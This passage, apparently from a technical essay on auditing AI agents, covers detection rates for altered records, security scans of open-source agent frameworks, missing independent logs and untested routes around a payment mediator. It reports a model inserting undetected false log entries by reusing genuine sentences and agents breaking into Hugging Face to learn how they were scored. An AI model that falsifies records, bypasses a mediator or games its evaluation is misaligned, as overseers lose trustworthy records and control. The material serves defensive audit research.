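| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had revised their method of alteration until a strong model could no longer pick out the altered copy. The AI readers also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. An outsider should therefore cite a record for every part of the verdict, and the assessor should check who wrote each record.

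### A scan of six open-source projects

Scanning a system's code takes less time than testing the system while it runs. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings and classed 269 of them (44 percent) as critical. Tool misuse, meaning tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it, accounted for 64 percent of the findings.

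*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which comes from the same research group. It checks Python code and configuration files for stored passwords, excessive permissions and paths by which untrusted text could reach a dangerous operation. On the group's own benchmark, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11 of the flaws.

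These findings concern security, and a system can be insecure and still auditable. For example, an agent could pass unchecked text to a shell while a separate mediator records every command. An agent whose code has no security flaws could also keep no log. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because a system with unvalidated inputs can't produce trustworthy records. On that argument, a bad scan result is a warning sign, but they acknowledge that the scan is only a proxy for auditability.

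Also, not every finding is a real flaw. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the program, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Many concerned privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives its extensions. *AgentLens* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the 44 vulnerabilities it reports in five popular agent applications, because its system triggered each one in a running agent.

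Dai and colleagues came closer to testing auditability. They examined the code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by their own software, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. The result applies to the frameworks as released, and a company using one could still add an external record.

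### Unlisted routes and behaviour under test

The assessor can't test a route nobody has thought of. If Ana's mailbox contains a forgotten bank password, the assessor could watch the agent make 300 flawless payments through the known tools without discovering that route. The bank's ledger would show a payment made with the password, but only if the agent made one during the test. For effects that leave no outside record, the assessor wouldn't have even that evidence.

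An adversary can find some gaps the designers missed. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of their checking method and asked it to add false entries that the method wouldn't detect. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A stricter version of the check, repaired after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second. The assessor could likewise give a capable agent a test account, a copy of the mediator's rules and the task of moving money without leaving a record. Even if the agent fails, a better attacker might succeed.

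An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, so an assessor can't assume that agents ignore how they are being evaluated. She can avoid this problem by using scripted calls to check whether the mediator records a particular route, because no model decides what to do. But scripted calls can't show which routes the agent would look for in ordinary work, when it had a reason to avoid the mediator and saw no sign of a test.

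The company can reduce this uncertainty by continuing some of the tests after the assessor leaves. It can mix known payments into ordinary work and compare every real payment with the bank statement each day. The company would then discover a new route soon after the agent first used it, but the money would already be gone.
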